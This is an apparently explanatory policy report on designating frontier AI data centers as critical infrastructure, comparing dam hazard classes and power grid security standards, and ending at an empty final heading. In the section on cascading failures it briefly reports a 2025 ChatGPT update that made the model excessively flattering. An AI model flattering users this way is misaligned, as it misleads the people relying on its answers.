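# Designating frontier AI training and serving facilities as critical infrastructure

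## What critical infrastructure means and how it differs from public works

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for systems and facilities, such as power grids, dams, banks and telephone networks, whose loss would badly harm a country. Designation is the official act that puts a sector, company, facility or service into that class. How well the class fits the data centers that train and run the most capable AI models depends on what designation protects a facility against and what it requires anyone to do.

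Whether a facility is critical infrastructure depends on the damage that would follow if it stopped working, regardless of who owns it. Public works are facilities that a government finances or procures for the community's use, such as roads, dams, sewers, schools and parks. Many facilities are both, including a big city's sewage plant. But a public beach is a public work whose closure would not harm the country, and a private payment network can be critical without being a public work. The private sector owns most US critical infrastructure, according to *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

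The same distinction applies to computing. A cluster of AI chips that a government bought for university researchers would be a public work, but losing it might matter little to national security. A company's data center could be critical infrastructure even if the public had no right to use it.

### How the US view changed

In the 1980s, "infrastructure" in American politics mostly meant public works, though the word had no agreed definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructures* describes a long dispute over whether the condition of roads, bridges, dams and wastewater systems amounted to a national crisis. In the mid-1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure and Key Assets* (2004), the growth of international terrorism led policymakers to reconsider what the word should cover. Concern shifted from the neglect of infrastructure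 to attacks on it.

President Clinton's Executive Order 13010 of July 1996 named eight critical infrastructures: telecommunications, electric power, oil and gas storage and transport, banking and finance, transportation, water supply, emergency services and continuity of government. It distinguished physical threats from computer-based attacks on the systems that control these infrastructures, and set up a commission to study the problem. The list included banks and telephone companies because the country depended on them, though they had hardly figured in the earlier debate over public works such as bridges and sewers.

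Clinton followed with Presidential Decision Directive 63 in 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the directive covered physical and computer systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government" and gave agencies five years to remove any significant vulnerability to attack. They were to work with private owners and, as far as feasible, avoid new regulation. The systems proved too large and interconnected for agencies to remove every significant vulnerability, so they settled for managing the risk.

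Shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act. The budget request for protecting it rose from $2.6 billion in the last request before the attacks to $12.2 billion for fiscal year 2004. By then officials treated nearly all of this work as counterterrorism. Hurricane Katrina complicated that view in 2005, when the levees around New Orleans, a most traditional kind of public works, failed without a terrorist attack. Policy has since expanded to cover storms, accidents and worn-out equipment as well as attacks, but the security framing has lasted. The White House's *Presidential Message on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience Month* (2026) describes critical infrastructure as "the backbone of our national defense".

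### The statutory test

The 2001 definition of critical infrastructure is still law, and many later statutes borrow it. It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" that are so important to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would do "debilitating" harm to security, the national economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these.

The definition covers single assets, such as one building, and systems, such as a network of thousands of buildings. It sets no condition about ownership or industry, so a private data center can qualify as well as a federal dam. The word "virtual" extends it to software and data, so a file holding an AI model could in principle be an asset. But the effects of a failure must be national, so a facility does not qualify if its failure would only bankrupt its owner or cut power to one town.

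"Incapacity or destruction" is the phrase that matters most for AI. To apply it, officials have to work out what would happen to the country if a facility stopped working or no longer existed. The phrase does not cover harm that a facility does while operating normally, or the copying of something inside it. US lists of critical infrastructure have not kept strictly to this test. According to *Critical Infrastructures*, the chemical industry seems to have been added mainly because a plant could supply material for a weapon of mass destruction, or because a disruption there could endanger the surrounding communities. Those are reasons to guard a plant even if the country could do without everything it makes. National monuments were also added, because an attack on one might kill many people or damage morale. *Critical Infrastructures* warned that such a fluid definition could complicate policy.

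The rest of the test requires a forecast of the damage that losing a facility would cause. The likelihood of an attack or accident is irrelevant; the Congressional Research Service describes the definition as "consequence oriented". Losing a facility does little damage if another can take over its work within the hour, so the forecast depends heavily on substitutes. Congress did not quantify "debilitating", so the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to choose its own measures. After 2009, its program for ranking individual assets used thresholds for deaths, economic loss, the length of mass evacuations and effects on national security.

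### Assets and functions

Officials can act on such a definition in two broad ways. Under an asset-based approach, they list the facilities whose loss would do the most harm and then harden them. Under a function-based approach, they try to keep a service going, whichever facility provides it, through spare capacity, contingency plans and common standards. If this works, each facility becomes less critical.

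The 2001 wording favors lists of assets, which are hard to draw up well. The Congressional Research Service notes that Allied planners in World War II had the same trouble when choosing what to bomb. They looked for the few industrial sites whose destruction would cripple the Axis war economy, but they had persistent difficulty finding them, and the enemy's economy often withstood raids that hit their targets.

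DHS had a similar problem with its National Asset Database, which held 160 key assets in 2003. In 2004 the department began asking states and territories for nominations, and by 2006 the database held 77,069 entries, ranging from nuclear plants and dams to petting zoos and water parks. The department's inspector general found many entries "whose criticality is not readily apparent", and no assurance that the truly critical sites were included. States also counted assets differently. San Francisco's light rail system was entered as one asset, while New York City listed its subway stations individually. In 2007 Congress required quality controls and a separate, classified list of priorities. In May 2021 that list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within DHS, and other users told auditors that the results were of little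 use, and some states had stopped taking part.

A list can also miss critical facilities because it is hard to see in advance how much depends on them. In January 2019, a fire broke out at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas distribution system from collapsing, and automakers temporarily shut down production. An official judging the station by its size would have been unlikely to expect such widespread effects.

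CISA took the other approach in 2019 with a set of 55 national critical functions, grouped under connect, distribute, manage and supply. It used them to trace how services in different industries depend on one another. Its definition of a function follows the statute closely, but it refers to "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" where Congress wrote "incapacity or destruction". CISA's wording is broader, since a service that keeps running but gives false results has been corrupted without losing its capacity. An AI model that an intruder had altered to give wrong answers would therefore fit CISA's wording better than the statute's. The theft of a model fits neither, because the original keeps running as before.

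A government that treats critical infrastructure as a set of assets would pick out particular AI data centers and ask about their fences, guards and backup power. If it focused on functions instead, it would ask whether the hospitals and banks that use a model could switch to another data center or another company's model, and how quickly.

### Sectors, lead agencies and the 2024 memorandum

The United States organizes critical infrastructure by sector. Each sector has at least one sector risk management agency, a federal agency that coordinates security with the sector's companies, and CISA is the national coordinator for all of them. The current list of sectors comes from President Biden's April 2024 *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22).

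| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| DHS | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| DHS and General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| DHS and Department of Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Department of Defense | Defense industrial base |
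| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Department of the Treasury | Financial services |
| Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

AI is not a separate critical infrastructure sector, but companies that build or host AI models already fit within the information technology sector, which includes hardware makers, software developers and service providers. New sectors are rarely added. An earlier DHS review considered adding space and the bioeconomy, but Biden's memorandum kept the number at 16. Under the memorandum, the Secretary of Homeland Security periodically reviews the list and recommends changes to the President.

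NSM-22 moved policy some way back toward assets. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) observes that the memorandum puts renewed weight on identifying and ranking particular assets and leaves out the 55 functions. The memorandum also introduced "systemically important entities", which are organizations that own or control infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause "nationally significant and cascading negative impacts". CISA was to list these entities to guide federal help, and regulators were to consider the list where appropriate. Because the designation applies to organizations, a company that runs dozens of replaceable data centers could qualify even if no single data center would. The list is not public, so an outsider cannot tell whether any AI company is on it.

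It is unclear how much of this still operates. CISA officials told GAO that the executive branch had paused activities under the memorandum after a March 2025 executive order called for a review of all such policies. In June 2026 the review was still going on, and the memorandum was no longer on the White House website.

### What the label brings

Membership in a US critical infrastructure sector mostly brings coordination and help. Companies in a sector form a council that meets with its government counterpart, and many join centers that share warnings about threats. CISA has offered free vulnerability scans, security assessments and advice. Owners remain responsible for their own sites and mostly decide what to spend on them. The Congressional Research Service finds little rigorous evidence on whether such partnerships lead companies to invest more than they would for business reasons alone.

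Federal support for critical infrastructure has also shrunk. In March 2025 DHS ended the legal framework that had let companies and agencies deliberate in confidence, which also closed its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the department had proposed a replacement after complaints from experts and infrastructure operators. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger) reported that CISA would roll back services that support critical infrastructure.

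Binding duties come from other statutes, as the chemical sector shows most clearly. CISA enforced antiterrorism standards at chemical plants until July 2023, when Congress let the program lapse. The House had voted 409 to 1 for an extension, but the extension stalled in the Senate. Chemicals are still a critical infrastructure sector, but CISA can now only recommend what it used to require. Pipelines moved from voluntary to binding rules, also without a change in designation. The Transportation Security Administration had held legal power over pipeline operators for years but preferred to work with them voluntarily. It issued binding directives only after a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. The power grid's mandatory security standards come from energy law.

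Federal cybersecurity regulation varies widely by sector. In June 2026, GAO counted 117 federal rules with cybersecurity requirements for private companies, from 37 agencies. Transportation had 22 sector-specific rules, and energy and finance had 19 each. GAO listed none for seven of the 16 sectors, though it cautions that its search may have missed some. Information technology had 15, but 14 of them are federal procurement rules, which bind companies that sell to the government, and the other concerns security labels for internet-connected products. An AI developer with no federal contracts could therefore belong to the information technology sector and have almost no obligations under its sector-specific rules.

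The label does have legal effects where another law refers to it. Federal sentencing guidelines provide for longer sentences when a hacker disrupts critical infrastructure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some states wrote CISA's advisory guidance on critical workers into their exemptions from closure orders, which gave it legal force there. The largest example may be a 2022 law that directs CISA to require companies in all 16 sectors to report serious cyberattacks and ransom payments. Under the proposed rule, companies would determine their own sector, and those above a certain size would have to report even if none of their facilities met the statutory test. CISA had planned to finish the rule in September 2026. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the rule was still pending at the end of that month, with important details unsettled.

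### What there is to protect in AI

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. To train one, developers link a large number of AI chips into a training cluster and run them together, often for weeks or months, while software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called model weights, until it performs well. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training. Running a finished model to answer users and other software is called serving, inference, or deployment. A company can serve one model from many data centers at once, and the same building may be used for training one month and serving the next. Losing serving capacity cuts off people who are using a model today, whereas losing a training cluster delays a future model.

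Infrastructure policy also deals with AI as a tool that operators use. A utility may use a model to forecast electricity demand, and a hospital may use one to read scans. The concern in these cases is whether the tool works safely in its setting, which the agency responsible for energy or health would naturally assess. Treating AI as infrastructure means looking at the data center or service behind the tool, whose failure could disrupt the utility and the hospital at the same time. The case for calling an AI service critical grows stronger as more operators rely on it without a fallback.

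US policy has addressed AI more as a tool or a threat than as something to protect. *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, CISA's explanation of NSM-22, lists advances in AI among the changes in the threat environment that made a new policy necessary. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that the plan, published in October 2026, mentioned AI only briefly.

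## Dams: classifying a facility by the harm its failure would do

Dams are one of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors. Since 1979, officials have classified them by the harm their failure would do, which is close to the forecast the statutory test requires. Much of what this ranking can achieve depends on how water behaves.

### The three hazard classes

The Army Corps of Engineers keeps the National Inventory of Dams, which Congress authorized after several failures in the early 1970s. One of them, the collapse of a mine-waste dam at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killed 125 people in 1972. A dam belongs in the inventory if it exceeds certain height and storage limits, or if its failure would seriously threaten life or property (Normand, 2023, *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role*).

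State and federal agencies assign each dam a "hazard potential" class based on the harm that would follow from the release of water or other stored contents if the dam failed or was operated wrongly. Agencies once labeled these classes inconsistently, some using A-B-C and others C-B-A, and set different death thresholds for the top class. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (1998) settled on three classes with fixed criteria. MapScaping, a mapping website that uses live data from the National Inventory of Dams, counted 92,469 dams in about May 2026.

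| Class | Deaths if the dam fails | Other losses | Dams | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None probable | Low, and mainly limited to the owner's property | 60,292 | 65% |
| Significant | None probable | Economic loss, environmental damage, or disruption of lifelines such as roads and power lines | 11,345 | 12% |
| High | One or more probable | Likely, but not necessary for this class | 16,823 | 18% |
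| Not yet determined | – | – | 4,009 | 4% |

A dam is classed as high hazard if its failure would probably kill even one person. Officials disregard far-fetched scenarios and people who would be in the water's path only by chance, such as an occasional hiker. Otherwise they classify the dam by the worst case, so a dam is high hazard if a breach during a flood would drown someone, even if a breach on a dry day might stay within the river channel. A dam whose failure could bring down another dam downstream must be classed at least as high as that dam.

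Under the guidelines, officials count only "incremental" harm, meaning the damage a failure would add to what the same flood or earthquake would have done anyway. They also don't lower their estimate of the harm to account for evacuation, because FEMA did not want emergency procedures to substitute for sound design and maintenance.

The hazard rating doesn't depend on the dam's condition or the chance that it will fail, so a sound dam above a city is still high hazard. Inspectors rate condition separately, as satisfactory, fair, poor or unsatisfactory. The dams that most need attention are high-hazard dams in poor or unsatisfactory condition. In 2025 there were 2,522 of them, about 15% of all high-hazard dams, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks*.

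The labels are easy to misread, especially because some agencies also use a separate rating for risk. In 2026 the Army Corps moved its Oahe Dam in South Dakota from "high risk" to "very high risk". The Corps' district commander said there was no immediate danger and that the dam would operate as before (Heidelberger 2026, *Army Corps Deems Oahe Dam “Very High Risk”*). The new rating moved Oahe to the front of the line for investment.

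A dam's class can also rise without any change to the dam. When developers build houses and schools on land that a failure would flood, a farm dam that once threatened only fields becomes high hazard. Engineers call this "hazard creep." Dam regulators generally have no say over local zoning, so they can reclassify the dam but cannot stop the construction.

The high-hazard class still sets a much lower bar than the statutory test, which most of its 16,823 dams would probably not meet. The class identifies dams whose failure could kill people, and a government that wanted a list of nationally critical dams would have to choose far fewer.

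### Maps, emergency plans and regulators

Engineers model where the water would go if a dam failed and draw an inundation map of the land it would cover. The owner uses the map in an emergency action plan, which describes the conditions that count as an emergency and what people should do in each. Local emergency managers help write the plan because they would run the evacuation. Most high-hazard dams have a plan, but *Dam Failure Inundation Explorer*, an independent project that uses 2026 inventory data, counts 2,470 that do not.

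Such maps make it possible to count the people at risk before a dam fails. *In Michigan, 100K live downstream of old, decrepit dams* (House, 2026) gives such a count for a whole state. The value of planning was clear in May 2020, when heavy rain broke Michigan's Edenville Dam and the flood badly damaged the Sanford Dam downstream. About 11,000 people had to evacuate and the water damaged more than 2,500 homes and other structures, but the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) reports no deaths or serious injuries.

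The information that helps residents may also help an attacker choose a target. After September 11, 2001, the Corps withheld dams' condition ratings from the public. It later released many of them, though KERO's *Condition of some US dams kept secret in national database* reported that agencies could still keep ratings confidential, including for some of the biggest dams. Since 2021 the inventory has offered public inundation maps, at first only for the Corps' own dams. Officials who listed the most important AI data centers would also have to decide how much to publish.

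No single agency regulates all dams. States regulate the safety of about 70% of those in the inventory, and federal agencies such as the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation are responsible for their own. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees Oroville, the California dam discussed below, and more than 2,500 other nonfederal hydropower dams, according to GAO's *Dam Safety*. Other federal agencies regulate dams at mines and nuclear sites. Responsibility for security is divided in much the same way. Federal owners protect their own dams, and FERC requires security assessments and plans at the hydropower dams where an attack would do the most harm. The safety classes are also relevant to security because FEMA counts a deliberate release of water as misoperation.

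A high classification does not ensure that anyone repairs a dam. Private owners hold about two-thirds of the dams in the inventory, and many cannot afford the work. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials put the cost of rehabilitating the most critical nonfederal dams at $37.4 billion. In California, the state auditor found 57 dams in poor or unsatisfactory condition in 2026, and calculated that failures at the 40 riskiest could endanger up to 1.5 million people. The state lacked the money to fix them. In 2017, legislators gave the state's water department the power to penalize negligent owners. State engineers had since referred the owners of 44 dams for enforcement, but Becker (2026) reports in *California's riskiest dams are closer to big cities than you think* that the department had never punished one.

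### Losing the service and releasing the water

A dam can do harm if it stops providing a service, such as drinking water, irrigation, electricity or flood control. It can also do harm by releasing what it holds back. The statutory test covers both kinds of harm, but hazard potential covers only the release. A reservoir that supplies a million people could therefore be low hazard if the land below it were empty.

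Oroville Dam in northern California, the tallest in the United States at 770 feet, came close to a disastrous release in February 2017. It helps control floods and belongs to the State Water Project, which supplies about 25 million people and 750,000 acres of farmland. The power plants at Oroville and smaller facilities nearby can generate 841 megawatts.

FERC required an outside investigation, so the state hired six specialists. According to their report (Independent Forensic Team, 2018), part of the main spillway's concrete chute broke away on February 7, when the spillway was carrying about 52,500 cubic feet of water per second, a third of the flow it had withstood in 1997. Operators closed the gates and found a large hole, but storms were still filling the lake.

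If the operators sent more water down the broken chute, the hole would grow. Debris from it had also partly blocked the river below, and the rising water threatened to flood the powerhouse. If they held the water back, the lake would spill over the emergency spillway, a long concrete weir at the top of a natural hillside. The spillway had never carried water. The operators looked for a flow just large enough to keep the lake below the weir. At several points they kept the flow down even though the danger to the powerhouse was clearly diminishing, and against the advice of engineers and geologists who had recognized how weak the hillside was.

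The lake topped the weir on the morning of February 11. The overflow peaked at about 12,500 cubic feet per second, less than 4% of what the emergency spillway was supposed to handle, but it cut deep gullies that eroded back toward the weir. On the afternoon of February 12, officials ordered about 188,000 people downstream to leave. Operators raised the flow down the damaged main spillway to about 100,000 cubic feet per second, and the overflow stopped that evening. Two days later officials replaced the order with a warning. The weir held and the dam itself did not fail. The Congressional Research Service (2019) puts the cost of emergency response and repairs at more than $1.1 billion.

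Those 188,000 people had to leave because they lived below the reservoir, whether or not they used its water or electricity. If Oroville had stopped supplying water and power without releasing anything, the harm would have fallen on customers over a much wider area, probably more slowly, and they would have had some time to ration or find other supplies. The distinction is less clear for flood control, because people downstream could be flooded if the dam could no longer hold back storm water. But for most purposes the two harms affect different people, and preparing for them means arranging spare supplies for customers and evacuation routes for people downstream.

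Protecting against one harm can also make the other more likely. The operators limited the flow partly to save the powerhouse, which provided part of the dam's service. According to the Independent Forensic Team, they did not properly weigh the danger this created at the emergency spillway. The team also noted that Oroville had a federal regulator, a leading state safety program and repeated reviews by reputable consultants, none of which had caught the weaknesses in the spillways. It concluded that complying with regulations is not enough to manage the risk.

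### A small dam in a critical sector

The Bowman Avenue Dam, in the suburbs north of New York City, is at the other end of the scale. According to SOFREP, it is 20 feet tall, has an opening about as wide as a small living room, and mainly keeps a brook from flooding the basements and ground floors of nearby houses. Bloomberg (2016) reported that many residents did not know it existed.

The Bowman dam became briefly famous in March 2016, when US prosecutors announced charges against seven Iranians who worked for companies sponsored by Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The charges mostly concerned attacks that overwhelmed the websites of 46 large companies, mainly banks, and at times locked out hundreds of thousands of customers. But the Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians* also alleges that one of the men, Hamid Firoozi, repeatedly broke into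 the dam's control system in August and September 2013. He could read the water level and temperature and check the status of the sluice gate. Normally he could also have moved the gate, but it was disconnected for maintenance. Mid-Hudson News (2016) put the cost of fixing the breached technology at $30,000.

The US attorney called the intrusion "a frightening new frontier in cybercrime". According to Westchester County, its county executive, Robert Astorino, conceded that the dam might seem inconsequential but argued that the attempt was not, because terrorists could use what they learned there anywhere else. He had a point, since many larger facilities also have remotely operated controls and a break-in at a small one can be a useful warning. That is a good reason to investigate the break-in and alert other operators, but it does not make the dam important to the country. Even if Firoozi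 had been able to move the gate, the worst result would probably have been local flooding.

The dams sector includes both Bowman and Oroville, so knowing that a dam belongs to the sector is little help in predicting what would happen if it failed. Similarly, a company's AI data centers might all belong to one critical sector, although losing one of them would cut off millions of users and losing another would delay some internal tests.

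### What carries over to AI

Officials could rank AI facilities much as they rank dams, by the harm a failure would cause, and assess each site's security separately. A company might then accept a high ranking more readily, since it would not imply poor security, and inspectors could start with the poorly protected sites where a failure would do the most harm.

The rule about incremental harm would also be useful. Officials would not count work that customers could quickly move to another provider during an outage, or harm from misuse that the same people could have done with other tools. Both estimates would be rougher than those from a flood model.

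A dam has one class, based on the harm from what it would release, but an AI facility would need a second class based on the harm from lost service. An outage at a data center that runs a widely used model could interrupt work in thousands of organizations without releasing anything dangerous. A building that stores an unreleased model might have no customers, yet the model's escape could do great harm.

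Emergency action plans, which dams use to prepare for failure, would also suit AI services. A plan could define what counts as an emergency and list whom the company must call, which customers it would restore first and what customers should do until service returns. FEMA gives no credit for evacuation when it classifies a dam. Under a similarly strict rule, a promise to improvise during an outage would not lower an AI service's class. Spare capacity that was already running and tested might lower it because, like a second spillway, it is part of the design.

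Hazard creep would be a bigger problem for AI than for dams. The harm a data center's failure would do grows when hospitals and banks start to rely on the model it runs, even if nothing in the building changes. New houses below a dam take months or years to build and anyone can see them, whereas a company can adopt an AI model in days and outsiders may never learn of it. FEMA has regulators review a dam's class at least every five years, which would be far too slow for a service whose users change from month to month.

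AI facilities have no good equivalent of the inundation map. Engineers can predict where water from a failed dam would flow, so officials can identify and warn the people in danger. The users of an AI service may live in dozens of countries. A customer list would help the provider plan for an outage, but it would miss people who depend on the model indirectly, such as the patients of a hospital that uses it. The list would be almost useless for misuse, because the victims of a fraud or cyberattack carried out with a stolen model may have had no dealings with the company that made it.

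A reservoir also empties only once, from one place. The flood weakens as it spreads, and the owner can reduce the danger to everyone downstream by lowering the lake in advance, as Oroville's operators did after the evacuation. But a model can be copied while the original stays where it is, and each copy can be used again somewhere else, so shutting down the original would not stop the copies.

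## The power grid: mandatory security rules for private operators

Private companies own most of the US power grid, as they do most AI data centers, but grid companies must meet detailed federal security standards or risk large fines. Congress replaced voluntary guidelines with enforceable rules in 2005, when it added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. It acted after a blackout in August 2003 that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The failure spread from Ohio, where power lines had sagged into trees while a software bug kept alarms from sounding in the local utility's control room.

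### How a grid standard becomes binding

Under section 215, FERC, the regulator that oversees Oroville Dam, certifies an outside organization to develop the grid standards. It chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit with roots in the utility industry. Drafting teams, drawn mostly from the industry, write a standard and publish it for comment. Utilities, power producers, large customers and other groups then vote, and a draft needs a two-thirds majority to pass. If NERC's board adopts it, FERC can approve it or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to deal with a particular problem by a deadline. It used that power in July 2026, in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), to demand rules for data centers.

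Approved standards apply to companies that own, operate or use the bulk power system, which includes high-voltage lines and larger power plants but not local distribution lines. These companies must register with NERC, and their registered roles determine which standards they must follow (Henry and Quigley 2026, *Texas RE Update*). Six regional organizations audit them, at least every three years for companies that run the main control centers.

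The law originally capped fines at $1 million per violation per day. In January 2025 FERC raised the cap to $1,584,648 to adjust for inflation. Actual penalties are usually far smaller. In 2019 a utility that the press identified as Duke Energy agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards, or about $79,000 each.

This system lets companies help write the rules they must obey. They know the equipment, and a rule that engineers from many utilities have debated is less likely to demand something impossible. They also have an interest in weak rules and long deadlines. FERC's power to order a standard limits how long the industry can delay one, though FERC still depends on NERC to write it.

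### High, medium and low impact

NERC's security standards carry the prefix CIP, for critical infrastructure protection. CIP-002 requires companies to sort the computer systems that control their equipment by the harm a failure could do. A system is in scope if its loss, degradation or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. Companies must ignore redundancy when judging this, so they cannot exclude a system just because it has a backup. The thresholds below come from the version that took effect in 2016.

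| Impact | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| High | Control centers that oversee reliability across a region, balance at least 3,000 megawatts (MW) of generation, or run certain large facilities in the medium class |
| Medium | Control systems shared by at least 1,500 MW of generation at one plant; substations at 500 kilovolts (kV) or more; well-connected substations at 200 to 499 kV; systems that can automatically cut off 300 MW of customers |
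| Low | Systems at the remaining control centers, plants and substations of the bulk power system |

A points system determines which substations between 200 and 499 kV are well connected. Each line of 200 to 299 kV counts for 700 points, and each line of 300 to 499 kV counts for 1,300. A substation is in the medium class if its lines total more than 3,000 points and connect it to at least three other substations. A substation with only 230 kV lines needs at least five of them to exceed 3,000 points.

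For high- and medium-impact systems, companies have to vet staff, control access to the equipment, review security patches on a fixed schedule and prepare recovery plans. The rules for low-impact systems are much lighter. A plant owner can therefore reduce its obligations by separating the controls of its generating units, so that no shared system can affect 1,500 MW. This also reduces the damage an intruder could do from one computer.

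The highest class consists entirely of control centers, each of which can affect dozens of power plants and substations at once. An AI company's equivalent might be the system that sends new versions of a model to all its data centers. Officials who ranked the company's buildings by size or electricity use could easily overlook that system.

Fixed criteria can also fall behind the technology. In March 2026, FERC issued a rule updating the CIP standards for virtualization, which lets one physical computer act as several (FERC, 2026). Ordinary data centers had used the technique widely since the 2000s.

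### Metcalf and physical attacks

The early CIP standards dealt mainly with computers. Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 16, 2013, someone cut underground telephone cables near Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation, outside San Jose, California. Soon afterward, one or more gunmen fired more than 100 rifle rounds at the substation and disabled 17 transformers, which leaked cooling oil and overheated. Operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took almost a month and cost about $15 million. Police never announced an arrest.

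The loss of the Metcalf substation did not have very serious consequences, but it raised the worry that a group could attack several substations at once, when there might be no way to reroute the power. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard. FERC approved the result, CIP-014, that November.

CIP-014 begins with a screening test that uses much the same voltage and point thresholds as CIP-002. If a substation meets the thresholds, its owner simulates its loss. If the loss could make the wider grid unstable, break it into separate pieces or set off cascading failures, the owner must assess the threats to the site and write a security plan. Outside reviewers check both the owner's list of such sites and the plan. The standard does not prescribe specific measures such as walls, cameras or guards.

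A substation can fail this test and still matter to the people it supplies. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for days, without endangering the wider grid. NERC's board had a revised version of the standard, CIP-014-4, on its agenda for adoption in mid-2026 (NERC, 2026).

The two-stage test would suit AI facilities. Officials could use a simple numerical threshold to identify large sites, then ask what would happen if each one stopped. For sites that serve users, a company could check the answer by taking a site offline in a planned exercise to see whether the others could handle its traffic.

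### Emergency orders

Since 2015 the Secretary of Energy has also had the power, under 16 U.S.C. 824o-1, to order owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure to take emergency measures without notice or a hearing. The President must first declare in writing that there is a grid security emergency, which can involve a cyberattack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

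The definition of critical electric infrastructure closely follows the 2001 law's test but sets a much lower threshold. It covers any part of the bulk power system whose loss would "negatively affect" security, the economy, or public health or safety, while the 2001 law requires a "debilitating" effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Secretary has full discretion in applying the definition during a declared emergency. A low threshold is easier to justify for emergency orders than for permanent regulation, because the orders are temporary and officials may have little time to debate what qualifies.

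The same law gives special status to the electrical equipment that supplies designated defense facilities. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14299 directed the Energy Department to begin designating AI data centers that are at its sites, or operate in coordination with them, as critical defense facilities where appropriate. This designation helps protect a data center's electricity supply but does not require the company to protect the models inside.

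For ordinary power shortages, the department uses an older authority, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which does not require an attack. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) reports that the department granted orders on emissions limits and backup generation during a heat wave in July 2026, when demand reached a record on the mid-Atlantic grid that PJM operates.

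Grid operators already know how to carry out most of the orders they might receive, such as starting a plant or cutting demand in one area. Emergency authority over AI providers would need a similar set of actions that the companies had practiced. Officials might want a provider to restore hospitals' access first, or to replace a faulty model with the previous one. If the provider hadn't prepared, carrying out either order could cause a second failure.

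### What carries over to AI

With numerical thresholds, AI companies would know in advance whether a rule applied to them. But megawatts, which are a good measure of what the grid loses when a power plant stops, don't capture well what the public loses when a data center stops. Two data centers can each draw 100 MW while one trains experimental models and the other answers questions for hospitals. A better threshold would be based on how many critical operators depend on a service and how long they would need to switch to another, though these numbers are much harder to audit than the voltage of a power line.

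Audits would transfer more easily, because inspectors could check whether an AI company vets its staff, logs access to its servers and tests its recovery plans, just as they do at a utility. They would need different skills to judge whether a model gave reliable answers.

Joint drafting would work less well for AI, which has only a few frontier developers. NERC draws on hundreds of companies, including buyers and sellers of power with opposing interests. Two or three AI developers could dominate a drafting committee, so cloud companies, hospitals, banks and security researchers would need enough votes to outweigh them.

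Grid rules also rely on an arrangement with the state that AI companies don't have. States usually give a utility a service territory and require it to supply everyone there on regulated terms. The utility can generally recover the cost of approved security work through its rates. An AI developer has no territory, can turn customers away and must compete for revenue. If the government required expensive protection, the developer might pass on the cost, drop its least profitable customers or leave the regulated part of the market. A rule meant to keep a service available would therefore need something like a utility's duty to serve.

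Grid equipment is also replaced less often than AI models and chips. A large grid transformer can last 40 years, so a standard that takes several years to write may still apply to most of the equipment it was written for. AI companies replace their models every few months and their chips every few years, so requirements such as testing backups and limiting access would stay relevant longer than rules about a particular model or type of chip.

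### Cascading failures and shared models

When a heavily loaded power line disconnects, its power shifts almost instantly to other lines, some of which may overload and disconnect too. Control room operators cannot react fast enough to stop this, so engineers have to leave spare capacity and install automatic equipment to contain the damage.

A failed data center does not push its work onto others in this way. Its operator can often pause a training run or send users' requests to another site. Too many redirected requests may overload the second site, but software can queue or refuse the excess. Users lose service for a while, but the chips are normally unharmed.

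A flaw in the model itself can reach far more people than a failing substation, because it affects users everywhere, while the substation mainly affects customers on the same grid. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that weaknesses in one model can spread through the software built on it, because only a handful of companies supply the models that other sectors use. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later, after many users had noticed. A subtler flaw in medical or engineering advice could go unnoticed for much longer.

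Once a company has found a fault in an AI model, repairing it is easier than repairing damage to the grid. A developer can restore an earlier model from one place, whereas a utility may wait more than a year for a large transformer. But restoring the earlier model does not undo decisions that people have already made on bad advice, and that model may have the same flaw.

A second data center running the same model protects a hospital if the first one catches fire, but not if the model makes an error. As a backup against such errors, the hospital needs a different model or a way to work without one. CIP-002 treats the misuse of a control system as seriously as its loss, and an AI standard would need similarly broad wording.

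### Data centers as a danger to the grid

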